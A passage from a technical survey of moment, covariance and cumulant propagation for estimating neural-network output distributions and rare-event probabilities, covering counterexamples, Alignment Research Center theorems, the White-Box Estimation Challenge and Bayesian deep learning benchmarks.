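Propagating covariances corrects a common and serious error, as in the earlier example of a network that averages copies of its input, but it does not help with the networks above. The rare switch has only one hidden neuron, so there are no covariances to propagate, and the ramp's estimate of 10⁻⁵³ already uses the exact covariance of its two ReLUs.

Covariances also leave out any relation that involves three or more neurons at once. Suppose neurons A and B are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and neuron C is their product. Each pair of neurons is independent, but any two determine the third. The sum A + B + C is 3 with probability 25% and −1 otherwise, so it exceeds 2 in 25% of cases. If C is instead minus the product, the sum is −3 or 1 and never exceeds 2. The means and covariance matrix are the same in both cases, so a method that keeps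 only those must give the same probability for both. The matched Gaussian gives 12.4%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example with two layers that repeat a computation. Let h be a pseudorandom function that returns 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer outputs x together with h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. A layer-by-layer model can't capture how h(x) depends on x, so it treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of outputting 1 as 0.5. The Center attributes the error to modelling one layer at a time, which discards the information about how the network computed each value.

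Keeping the covariance of every pair of values in the whole network, across layers, does not solve the problem either. Christiano, Neyman and Xu do this in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) for arithmetic circuits, which combine random inputs by addition and multiplication. At each multiplication, they assume that the values involved are jointly Gaussian. On small random circuits and shallow networks, they found that the estimates were often much more reasonable than those from means alone. But they write that it is easy to construct circuits where the result is worse than no estimate at all.

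Their update rules can give the wrong mean even for a short circuit. Take a standard normal X and compute X², then X³ = X²·X, then X⁴ = X³·X. The rules give X⁴ a mean of 1, but the true mean is 3. If the circuit instead computes X⁴ as X²·X², the same rules give 3, so the estimate depends on the order of the multiplications. For X³·X − 3X², the true mean is 0 and the rules give −2, which is worse than guessing zero without looking at the circuit.

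Christiano and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption partly on the grounds that when the values are not jointly Gaussian, it is unclear which way the error should go. This fits the evidence from trained networks, where Thompson and colleagues found tails that were too thin, whereas one of the methods that Parulekar and Liu compared tended to overestimate. That method whitens recorded activations, applying a linear map that makes their components uncorrelated. It then recombines parts of different activations as if the parts were independent, which turns n recorded activations into n² artificial ones. Uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and the heavy tails and outliers in language-model activations can survive whitening. Moment propagation is a different method, but it also relies on correlations to describe how the parts depend on each other.

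### Relying on width

Greater width helps in typical cases, where the central limit argument applies. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center proved that, for networks with random weights and polynomial activations, their estimates of the mean output become accurate as width grows. Their method propagates higher cumulants as well as covariances, and it also did well on fairly rare events in random networks.

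Because that guarantee is an average over random weights, a mean squared error of ε² allows up to 1% of the networks to have an error above 10ε, and the theorem does not identify which ones. Random weights would rarely produce a switch that activates rarely but has a large effect. But training selects weights for their behavior, and a person can choose weights to hide a trigger. According to the Alignment Research Center, treating a trained network as a random one "would produce a terrible estimate" of the chance that it behaves catastrophically.

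The trigger table shows that a wide layer does not guarantee an accurate Gaussian estimate. Even if the ordinary variation B is the sum of ten thousand small contributions from different neurons, and so almost perfectly Gaussian, adding the switch with a jump of 20 still gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ and a true probability of 0.00135. Both numbers are the same whether the layer has ten neurons or ten million.

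A theorem can cover particular weights instead of an average over them. *Wide stochastic networks* (2021) bounds the error of the Gaussian estimate for a network with random weights and a fixed input, over any convex set of outputs, such as all outputs above a threshold. Like the Berry–Esseen bound, this bound shrinks as one over the square root of the width, and its constant can be computed from the network's parameters. Adding the bound to the estimate would give a sound upper bound on the violation probability. But even with a single output, the constant is at least 8 if its universal factor is set to the paper's limit of 4, so an error bound of 0.001 would require at least 64 million neurons.

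To measure the effect of width, Thompson and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths from 8 to 256 units on a standard regression dataset and compared the propagated distributions with Monte Carlo sampling. At 128 units, the total variation distance for deterministic variational inference averaged 0.017 over the test inputs and reached 0.064 at the worst input, where the method got the probability of some set of outputs wrong by about 6 percentage points. Even the average distance, though small for many purposes, does not rule out a large relative error in a probability of 0.00001.

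The largest errors occurred where training data was scarce. In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues trained a network on noisy points from a sine curve, with none between −1 and 1. Deterministic variational inference and covariance propagation agreed closely with sampling where there was data but underestimated the uncertainty in the gap. Testing only on inputs like the training data would have missed this error.

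Wu and colleagues list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. They expect a method would need access to the training history, or to the process by which an adversary chose the weights, to find the structure a random network lacks. They suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, but leave that idea to future work.

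## Comparisons with heavy sampling on random networks

When a network is too large to solve by hand, researchers can run it on a very large sample of inputs, treat the result as the true answer, and measure the error of each fast estimate against it. To test more than one network, they usually draw networks at random from a fixed distribution, called an ensemble. A common ensemble draws every weight independently from a Gaussian.

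The average error over several random networks is a good guide to the error on another network from the same ensemble, but not to the error on trained networks or networks built to hide a trigger. It also does not bound the error on any single network. Checking an estimate of a small probability requires a reference sample large enough to contain many of the rare events.

### Networks with three inputs

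Kuang and Lin generated 36 networks with three inputs and one output. Half have five hidden layers of 400 neurons, and half have 20 hidden layers of 100. The networks use the five nonlinearities that the paper's formulas cover, with and without residual connections. Twenty networks kept their random initial weights. Kuang and Lin trained the other 16 to fit ten randomly generated data points, which is much lighter training than practical networks receive.

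Each network received Gaussian inputs with variances of 0.01, 1 and 100, giving 108 test cases. The reference for each case came from about 1.3 million runs of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random draws with points that cover the input space more evenly and usually has a smaller error for the same number of runs.

Kuang and Lin compared moment matching with diagonal propagation, linearisation and two versions of the unscented transform. With three inputs, the older version of the transform places its sigma points 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. The current standard version places them about 0.002 standard deviations away, so, like linearisation, it relies on the network's behaviour very close to the mean.

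To score each rule, they took the Gaussian with the reference sample's mean and variance and computed the KL divergence from it to the rule's Gaussian. For a single output this is

½·(r − 1 − ln r + d²/v),

where v is the estimated variance, r is the reference variance divided by v, and d is the difference between the two means. If the mean is right, a variance estimate that is 10% too low scores 0.0029, and one that is 1% too low scores 0.000025. Small errors therefore count roughly by their square.

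At an input variance of 100, the older unscented transform's KL divergence was a median of 33 times that of moment matching, compared with 340 times for linearisation and 2,000 times for the standard unscented transform. The linearisation median covers only 32 of the 36 networks, because the other four gave no finite result. Four of the networks use step functions, whose slope is zero, so linearisation presumably gave them a variance of zero. At an input variance of 0.01, where a tangent should fit well, moment matching still had a lower KL divergence than linearisation in all 32 cases.

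These ratios rank the rules, but even the best rule may be inaccurate, since a score 340 times better than a very bad one can still be bad. Kuang and Lin also drew only one network from each ensemble, so their results do not show how much the error varies within an ensemble.

Because the KL score ignores the shape of the output distribution, Kuang and Lin also computed the Wasserstein distance between each Gaussian and the sampled outputs. This distance depends on the shape but is insensitive to rare events. Moving one part in 100,000 of the probability by ten standard deviations changes the distance by only 0.0001 standard deviations.

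With three inputs, all 400 neurons in a layer depend on the same three random numbers, so the central limit theorem gives little reason to expect a Gaussian. In a separate test, Kuang and Lin gave every neuron its own randomness. They held the input of the network with 20 hidden layers at zero and made each neuron output 1 or −1 at random, with probabilities set by its pre-activation. The propagated Gaussian agreed well with a million sampled outputs.

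### Cumulants and Hermite coefficients

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center tested cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu had introduced for arithmetic circuits. The method carries higher cumulants through the network as well as means and covariances, so it keeps more of the distribution's shape.

A layer's first-order cumulants are the means of its neurons, and its second-order cumulants are their covariances. The third-order cumulant of three neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means. The fourth-order cumulant of four neurons is the average product of their four deviations, minus the value that average would have for a Gaussian with the same covariances. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian.

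Higher cumulants can distinguish distributions with identical covariances. In the earlier example with three neurons that are each 1 or −1, the third-order cumulant is 1 when the third neuron is the product of the other two and −1 when the third neuron is the negative of that product.

Each output cumulant of a linear map is a weighted sum of input cumulants of the same order. This step is exact for any distribution that has those cumulants, but it takes a lot of computation. The third-order cumulants of a layer with 256 neurons form a table of nearly 17 million entries, although many are duplicates.

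Wu and colleagues write a nonlinearity as a sum of Hermite polynomials in t, the number of standard deviations from the mean. The first four are 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. Under a Gaussian, the average product of any two different Hermite polynomials is zero, so each term captures a part of the function that the others cannot.

The k-th Hermite coefficient is the k-th derivative of the neuron's mean output with respect to its mean input. The same derivatives appear in the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. For a ReLU with a standard normal input, the coefficients of orders 0 to 4 are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399.

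The coefficients show how departures from a Gaussian change a neuron's mean output. To leading order, the mean output is

Gaussian mean + (κ₃/6)·c₃ + (κ₄/24)·c₄,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of the neuron's own pre-activation, and c₃ and c₄ are the Hermite coefficients.

The third-order correction helps in the earlier two-ReLU network whose second pre-activation is z − 1. The true mean output is 0.083, but moment matching gives 0.046. The third cumulant of z is 0.326 and c₃ is 0.709, so the correction adds 0.039 and brings the estimate to 0.085. When the second pre-activation is −z, the true mean is 0 and moment matching gives 0.086. The correction lowers this estimate only to 0.051, because a single correction cannot turn a Gaussian into a distribution that is never positive.

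### The order K

K is the highest cumulant order that the algorithm tracks, and K = 2 gives covariance propagation. The table lists the leading operation count for a ReLU network with L hidden layers of width n, and the rate at which the squared error shrinks as n grows.

| K | What the algorithm carries | Operations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | means and one average variance | 4n²L | 1/n |
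| 2 | means and covariances | 7n³L | 1/n² |
| 3 | also third cumulants | 30n³L² | 1/n³ |
| 4 | also fourth cumulants | 24n⁴L² | 1/n⁴ |

The counts for K = 3 and K = 4 are for a factorised version of the algorithm, which stores the largest table of cumulants in compressed form without changing the answer.

One forward pass takes about 2n² operations per layer, and covariance propagation takes about as many operations as 3.5n passes, or 900 at width 256. Sampling with that many passes has a squared error of 1/(3.5n) of the output's variance. Covariance propagation's squared error shrinks as 1/n², so at a fixed depth it must eventually fall below sampling's as the network gets wider.

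Wu and colleagues found that these rates depend on treating a neuron's own variance separately. In a wide random network, two different neurons typically have a correlation of order 1/√n, or about 0.06 at width 256. At that correlation, the second term of the covariance series for two ReLUs with zero means is only about 2% of the first, so one term is enough. A neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so using only the first term there would give a ReLU output a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width.

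Their algorithm therefore computes variances from exact formulas and covariances from the short series. When K is odd, it also tracks one number that summarises the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the width grew.

By the same reasoning, Wu and colleagues expect Kuang and Lin's exact covariance formulas to make little difference in wide random networks with many inputs. The formulas matter more with three inputs, because neurons that share so few sources of randomness can be strongly correlated.

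### The average-case theorem

Wu and colleagues prove their theorem for fixed depth and polynomial nonlinearities. The input has n independent standard normal entries, where n is also the width, and the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. For each output, the squared error in the estimated mean over random inputs, averaged over the random weights, is at most a constant times n^(−K).

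The proof uses the fact that higher cumulants tend to shrink as the layers get wider, so omitting those above order K causes less error as n grows.

Wu and colleagues also compare running times for a target squared error of ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and their basic algorithm takes at most a constant factor longer. Once ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller, the factorised version takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling.

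The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no numerical error for a network of width 256. It describes what happens as the width grows with K fixed. At fixed width, raising K need not make the estimate converge to the truth, and Wu and colleagues list narrow networks as an open problem.

### Measurements at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. For each combination of width and depth, Wu and colleagues drew five sets of random weights and ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) inputs. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single run's output, so that plain sampling with N runs scores 1/N.

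At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised algorithms had about 1,000 times lower squared error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

The error followed the predicted n^(−K) rate at large widths, and the results for GELU and tanh networks were similar. In narrow networks, especially deep ones, the algorithms did poorly, and increasing K sometimes made the estimate worse. In some of these cases the squared error was more than ten times that of a single random run.

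Every layer adds an approximation error, while sampling error does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network of depth L and width n, the normalised squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly follow this pattern. Under the conjecture, a network that is twice as deep must be twice as wide to keep the same bound.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When Wu and colleagues timed their code on graphics processors, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they generally did worse against sampling than they do by operation count. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a small fraction of the operations that run in slow Python code.

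### A test on rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested small probabilities, which are closer to a violation probability than a mean output is. In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, they replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, so a neuron's mean output is the probability that its input exceeds 3.

They grouped the results from 205 random seeds by the size of the true probability. For each group, they divided the root-mean-square error by the root-mean-square probability. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as many operations as plain sampling with N = 5,695 runs, which was unlikely to produce events much rarer than 1/N, or about 1 in 5,700.

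Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities of about 1.8 in a million, which is 100 times lower than 1/N for N = 5,695 sampling runs. At that probability, sampling with N runs has a typical error of about ten times the probability itself, and it would need more than six million runs to reach 30%.

Another baseline estimated the mean and variance of the step function's input from samples, then computed the probability from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. It did about as well as propagating the mean and variance without sampling, so most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. A baseline that also estimated the third cumulant from samples did better, but cumulant propagation did better still, which suggests that it computes third cumulants more accurately than sampling does at that sample size.

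Cumulant propagation beat every baseline until the probability fell to about 2 in 100 million, almost 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. At small enough probabilities, no method did much better than always answering zero.

This is good evidence that a non-Gaussian correction can estimate fairly rare events in random networks. However, a root-mean-square error does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low, which a user who wants a bound needs to know. The rare events in the test also came from many small contributions adding up, unlike the rare switch from the earlier counterexamples, which fires with probability 0.00135 and has a skewness of 27 and a standardised fourth cumulant of about 736. There is no reason to expect an expansion that relies on small higher cumulants to work for that switch.

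The imitation experiment mentioned earlier was a small test with weights changed by training. A network with eight neurons per hidden layer learned to imitate a random one with 16. Training with gradients from covariance propagation was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples with the same amount of arithmetic. One reason may be that the guarantees for covariance propagation cover only random weights. Another may be that sampling errors tend to average out over many training steps, while a systematic error in the propagated estimate can push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step.

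### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited the public to improve on these algorithms in a contest run by the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each entry received the weights of a random ReLU network and had to predict the average output of every neuron under standard normal inputs, using any method, including sampling.

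Hilton and colleagues started with random networks because accurate estimation is hard for trained networks, even tiny ones. They hope to build a good method for random weights first, then adapt it to each step of training.

The score was the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1, so using less than a tenth of the budget did not improve the score further. AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by running each team's chosen entry on new networks generated from an unpublished random seed. This guards against entries fitted to the public networks, but the new networks still come from the same ensemble.

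Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods there tended to be variations of sampling. Some contestants used carefully spread sets of inputs that included the negative of every input, and skipped neurons that never activated.

The table gives results from *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), in which one contestant measured how far moment propagation fell behind. Pepper developed the paper with AI systems, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the text.

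| Method | Squared error in last layer | Share of arithmetic budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian covariance propagation | 59 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8% |
| Pepper's learned propagator | 15 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4% |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4% |
| Learned propagator given true means and covariances at every layer | 0.81 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4% |

Covariance propagation had about 15 times the squared error of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling but used about a twelfth of the arithmetic. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's LLM-assisted digest of contestants' write-ups, reports that covariance propagation and plain sampling had about the same error with equal computation (a ratio of 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.38).

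Sampling had the advantage under the contest's scoring because its accuracy improves with more computation. Covariance propagation finishes after 0.8% of the budget and cannot use the rest. Pepper calculated that the obvious next step, tracking all third cumulants, would have taken between 1.4 and 3.4 times the whole budget.

Pepper traced the main error to each neuron's own third and fourth cumulants. When Pepper supplied their true values to the formula for the mean output, the final squared error fell from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about 500. The formula worked well with the true cumulants, but obtaining them was difficult.

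In the last layer, the median absolute skewness of the pre-activations was 0.43. An equally weighted sum of 256 independent ReLU outputs with standard normal inputs would have a skewness of 0.10, and random weights of both signs would usually bring it closer to zero. The neurons were therefore far from independent by that depth.

Pepper's propagator approximates the third cumulants with a table of n² numbers instead of n³ and applies corrections learned from 499,000 random networks. The table captured only about half of the variation in the true third cumulants, and the propagator's squared error was 3.9 times that of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same amount of arithmetic.

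The intermediate values in such a tuned method can be wrong even when the final answer is good. Giving a version of Pepper's propagator the true means at every layer barely changed its error, giving it the true covariances cut the error to about a third, and giving it both cut the error by a factor of more than 20. jamesrahenry reports a similar result from another contestant, whose final answer became 8.5 times worse when the true variances replaced the estimated ones. The contestants attribute this to tuned errors that partly cancel. An accurate final mean is therefore weak evidence that the method's variances, or any probabilities computed from them, are accurate.

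A team called Puffi compressed the fourth cumulants instead. According to jamesrahenry, its method had 77% less squared error at layer 32 than cumulant propagation with K = 3, but still almost eight times as much as a strong quasi-Monte Carlo method. The team also fitted the growth of the errors with depth L to a power law and found exponents of 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4, not far from the 3 and 4 that Wu and colleagues conjectured.

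Moment propagation also helped within sampling methods. Puffi used an analytic estimate of the first nine layers to correct the sampling error there, then carried that correction through to the last layer. This lowered the final squared error by 17.6% on average and improved the estimate on 34 of 50 networks. It did not help on the other 16, although all 50 came from the same ensemble.

### Wider and shallower networks

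For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant commented under AIcrowd's announcement that the winners would be named on 15 November.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, an August 2026 entry written largely by language models, compares two methods on 100 public networks. Covariance propagation used 2.4% of the budget and had a squared error of 4.05 × 10⁻⁶. A refined sampling method used about 7% of the budget and had 2.65 times that error. Before the change, at the Phase 1 size, covariance propagation was only level with plain sampling.

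The same entry tested a more exact covariance formula. Adding the second term of the covariance series increased the error by 1.2% on a single generated network. One network is little evidence, but the result fits Wu and colleagues' expectation that exact covariances matter little in wide, random networks.

The submitted method averaged the two estimates, with a weight of 0.75 on covariance propagation and 0.25 on sampling. Their errors were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, and sampling had 2.65 times the squared error of covariance propagation. If the errors were exactly uncorrelated, the best weighted average would have 73% of the squared error of covariance propagation alone. The submitted average had 75%.

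Combining a propagated estimate with independent random runs adds an error of unknown size and sign that does not shrink with more runs. The confidence interval from the runs alone therefore no longer holds for the combined estimate, even if that estimate is more accurate on average.

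## Results on prediction tasks with uncertain weights and inputs

Researchers developed moment propagation mainly to train Bayesian neural networks without sampling noise and to attach an uncertainty to every prediction. They usually judge a method by how well its predictions fit held-out data. This score depends on the model and its training as well as on the propagation rule, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the rule itself.

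### The variance of a sum with random weights

In a Bayesian network, each pre-activation adds up products of two random numbers, a weight and an output of the previous layer. Let the weight W have mean M and variance V, let the output z have mean m and variance v, and let the two be independent. The average of Wz is Mm. The average of its square is (M² + V)(m² + v), and subtracting M²m² leaves

Var(Wz) = M²v + Vm² + Vv.

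The term M²v comes from the uncertain output, Vm² from the uncertain weight, and Vv from both being uncertain. With M = 2, V = 0.25, m = 3 and v = 1, the terms are 4, 2.25 and 0.25, which sum to a variance of 6.5. A fixed weight of 2 would give a variance of 4. If the outputs are independent, the variance of the pre-activation is the sum of these variances over all inputs, plus the variance of the bias.

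Modelling correlated outputs requires propagating covariances as well as variances. If the weights are independent, they affect the covariance between two different pre-activations only through their means, and their randomness adds only to each pre-activation's own variance. The input is fixed in the first hidden layer, so with independent Gaussian weights that layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian and independent.

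### Deterministic variational inference

Variational inference trains a Bayesian network by choosing, from a simple family of distributions over the weights, the member q that is closest to the posterior. In practice this means maximising

average over q of log p(y | x, w) − KL(q ‖ prior),

where p(y | x, w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the observed value y. The average rewards fitting the data, and the KL term penalises moving away from the prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before training. The KL term has a formula when both distributions are Gaussian, but the average has none for a nonlinear network. The usual approach draws a few sets of weights and averages over them, which makes the gradients noisy.

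Deterministic variational inference, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces those draws with moment propagation. The log-probability depends on the weights only through the network's final outputs, so an average over the outputs' distribution gives the same result as an average over the weights. For regression, the network has two outputs, a predicted value f and the logarithm ℓ of the noise variance in the data. Let F and L be their means, S_f and S_ℓ their variances, and C their covariance. If the two outputs are jointly Gaussian, the average is exactly

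−½ · [log 2π + L + (S_f + (F − C − y)²) · exp(S_ℓ/2 − L)].

When the noise variance is known to be 1, this simplifies to −½ · [log 2π + S_f + (F − y)²]. Training then penalises the prediction's variance and squared error equally, while the KL term keeps the weights from becoming too certain. The trained network predicts a Gaussian with mean F and variance S_f + exp(L + S_ℓ/2), the sum of the uncertainty from the weights and the noise in the data.

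This calculation assumes Gaussian pre-activations, which Wu and colleagues justify with the central limit argument. To check this assumption, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on 500 points and compared the calculated output distribution at one input with 20,000 samples. The match was excellent before and after training. With five hidden layers, it was good at 125 and 25 units per layer but poor at 5. They made these comparisons by eye, and only about two of the 20,000 samples would fall in the most extreme 1 in 10,000 of outputs.

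The method also needs the covariance of two ReLU outputs, for which Wu and colleagues had no closed form. Let a and b be the two pre-activation means divided by their standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and let r be their correlation. They approximate the covariance by

s₁s₂ · [r·Φ(a)·Φ(b) + exp(−Q)].

The term r·Φ(a)·Φ(b) is exact in the limit where one neuron is always on. The correction exp(−Q) shrinks toward zero as the means move away from zero. Q is a quadratic in a and b, chosen so that the correction has the right value and curvature at a = b = 0. With zero means, the result is exactly the arc-cosine formula. With a = b = 1, unit variances and r = 0.5, the approximation gives 0.36251 and the exact covariance is 0.36254. This error is far smaller than the errors from the Gaussian replacement in the two-ReLU examples.

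The remaining choice is the prior. Variational training is sensitive to the prior's variance, and there is little to guide the choice. Wu and colleagues give each layer its own prior variance s and set it from the weights during training, a procedure known as empirical Bayes. For a layer with N weights, their setting is

s = (sum of M² + V over the layer's weights + 20) / (N + 4),

which for a large layer is close to the average squared weight. They warn against taking this too far. If every weight had its own prior mean and variance, the prior could copy q exactly, the KL term would vanish, and training would reduce to ordinary maximum likelihood.

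### Benchmark scores

The forerunner of this method was probabilistic backpropagation, which José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams published in 2015. It uses assumed density filtering to update a Gaussian over the weights after each data point. Each update passes means and variances forward through the network, then uses gradients of the resulting log-probability to adjust the mean and variance of every weight. Probabilistic backpropagation uses diagonal propagation and assumes the same noise level for all inputs.

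Wu and colleagues tested their method on nine standard regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the largest dataset). They trained on 90% of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The score is the average log-likelihood, which is the log of the predicted probability density at the true value, so higher is better. The table shows six of the datasets. The scores for probabilistic backpropagation come from earlier experiments by others.

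| Dataset | Training with 10 samples | Deterministic, diagonal | Deterministic, full covariance | Deterministic, constant noise | Probabilistic backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | −2.46 | −2.42 | −2.41 | −2.58 | −2.57 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.07 | −3.06 | −3.23 | −3.16 |
| Energy | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.01 | −2.09 | −2.04 |
| Naval | 5.94 | 6.22 | 6.29 | 5.84 | 3.73 |
| Protein | −2.87 | −2.84 | −2.85 | −2.94 | −2.97 |
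| Yacht | −0.68 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −1.41 | −1.63 |

The largest gain over sampling, 0.35 on the naval data, means the density at the true values was typically about 40% higher. Wu and colleagues attribute such gains to the absence of gradient noise, since both methods should reach the same score with unlimited samples and time.

Much of deterministic variational inference's advantage over probabilistic backpropagation comes from letting the noise level vary with the input. With constant noise, it did slightly worse than probabilistic backpropagation on the concrete and energy data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior instead of fitting a Gaussian to it, scored higher than deterministic variational inference on seven of the nine datasets.

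The benchmark could hardly have separated the diagonal version from the full one, though Wu and colleagues call it surprising that the diagonal version did almost as well. With one hidden layer, a fixed input and independent weights, the hidden neurons are uncorrelated. The networks also never pass a Gaussian approximation through a second nonlinearity, which is where moment propagation starts to go wrong. *Vector Quantized Bayesian Neural Network Inference for Data Streams* (2019) similarly criticizes most sampling-free Bayesian networks of the time, which researchers had tested with only a couple of layers on low-dimensional data.

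### How training hides propagation error

A propagation rule can be wrong and still score well, because training adapts the weights to it. Kuang and Lin give a toy example in which a network outputs aZ, where Z is standard normal and a is a trainable weight, so the output has variance a². Suppose a faulty rule computes the variance as 2a instead, and the data have mean 0 and variance σ². Training with this rule leads to a = σ²/2, where the rule gives exactly σ². The forecasts then match the data perfectly, so no held-out score can reveal the mistake.

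The network's real output has variance σ⁴/4. If σ = 4, training sets a to 8, and the rule gives a standard deviation of 4 when the true one is 8. If an output above 16 is a violation, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.0032%, while the true probability is 2.3%, about 700 times higher. If σ = 1, the rule instead gives twice the true standard deviation. Running the network on random draws would quickly reveal either error.

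Kuang and Lin separated training from propagation so that the weights could not adapt to any propagation rule. For each of eleven regression datasets, they trained a Bayesian network with one hidden layer by sampling. They then drew a million sets of weights for each of up to 1,000 test inputs and used the mean and variance of the resulting predictions as the ground truth. They scored six rules by KL divergence from this ground truth: their own exact formulas, and the covariance series of Wright and colleagues with one to five terms.

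On the two datasets Kuang and Lin highlight, Parkinson's disease and concrete strength, the series became more accurate with each added term, and the exact formulas did best. They report an overall improvement over the earlier method of about a factor of ten in KL divergence. With independent weights and one hidden layer, the hidden neurons are uncorrelated, so the difference must come from the neurons' own variances, where the series converges most slowly.

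This is a better test of a propagation rule than held-out likelihood, but a single hidden layer gives little evidence of how errors grow with depth, and the KL score again does not account for the tails.

### Larger networks and fitted corrections

*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) also separates training from propagation, starting from an already fitted distribution over the weights. It applies the random-weight formula at linear layers and linearises each activation function. In attention layers, it treats the attention pattern as fixed and only the values being combined as random. Unlike the earlier work, it then multiplies the predicted variance by a factor chosen to maximise the likelihood of a validation set.

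On eleven regression datasets, this method generally scored better than averaging over 1,000 samples. On the concrete dataset, with a Gaussian fitted around the trained weights, its negative log-likelihood was 0.234, compared with 1.612 for sampling (lower is better). The method approximates the same forecast that the samples estimate, so its better scores can't come from estimating that forecast more accurately. They must have another cause, such as the fitted factor or errors that happened to improve the forecasts.

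Li and colleagues also compared linearisation with moment matching on image classification. On handwritten digits, linearisation had a negative log-likelihood of 0.095 and moment matching 0.867. The moment-matching classifier was 95% accurate, but its confidence was off by 50 percentage points on average, so it was probably severely underconfident. On random networks, Kuang and Lin found that moment matching agreed with sampling much more closely than linearisation did. These findings are compatible because a rule can approximate a network's output distribution more closely and still produce worse forecasts.

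Li and colleagues also tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with uncertain weights in its last four blocks. They write that it systematically outperformed sampling, but their scores on three yes-or-no tasks are mixed. On one task its accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 66.5% for sampling. On another it was right half of the time with a negative log-likelihood of 0.694, about what a model would get by always giving each answer a probability of 50%.

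In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates can be used to decide when a model should decline to answer. They measured the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate on those questions at or below 0.5%. The baseline that needs the least compute is the mean network, which sets every weight to its average and ignores the uncertainty. The table gives results for two models that answer questions about images.

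| Method | Running time, in forward passes | Share answered, visual reasoning (BEiT-3 model) | Share answered, visual questions (ViLT model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | about 1 | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Linearisation (Li and colleagues) | about 2 | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| Calibrated propagation (Wieczorek and colleagues) | 2.2–2.5 | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| Four samples | 4 | 14.0% | 10.5% |

The visual reasoning figures have standard errors of two to three percentage points, so small differences mean little. Still, linearisation gave no benefit over ignoring the uncertainty. Wieczorek and colleagues explain that linearisation leaves the mean at every layer the same as in the mean network. Its single correction factor rescales all the variances together, so it does not change which questions look most uncertain.

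Wieczorek and colleagues' own method matches the moments of each activation function, so the variance also affects the means. It needed a new rule for layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own spread. The existing rule uses the spread of the mean vector, while the new one uses the expected spread, which also includes the average variance of the entries. They found that the new rule gave results closer to those from sampling.

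The method keeps only variances, because storing covariances would take roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times more memory. According to the paper, errors from the diagonal and Gaussian assumptions accumulate with depth. The method compensates for them with a scaling factor at each of several layers, fitted using the likelihood of held-out data. Replacing the layer factors with a single one at the output reduced the average share of questions answered across six benchmarks from 19.1% to 16.6%.

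These factors improve the forecasts, but they do not necessarily correct the variances inside the network. They can hide propagation errors, as training does in Kuang and Lin's toy case. A fitted factor is reasonable for forecasting on data like the validation set, but it is not guaranteed to work on other data, where the propagation error may differ in size.

### Uncertain inputs in reinforcement learning and filtering

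Moment propagation is also useful when the weights are fixed and the input is uncertain. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns to control a system, such as a simulated robot, from recorded data alone. Many methods first learn a model that predicts the next state as a Gaussian. A value network then estimates the total future reward from that state. Because the algorithm favors actions whose value it overestimates, cautious methods subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate.

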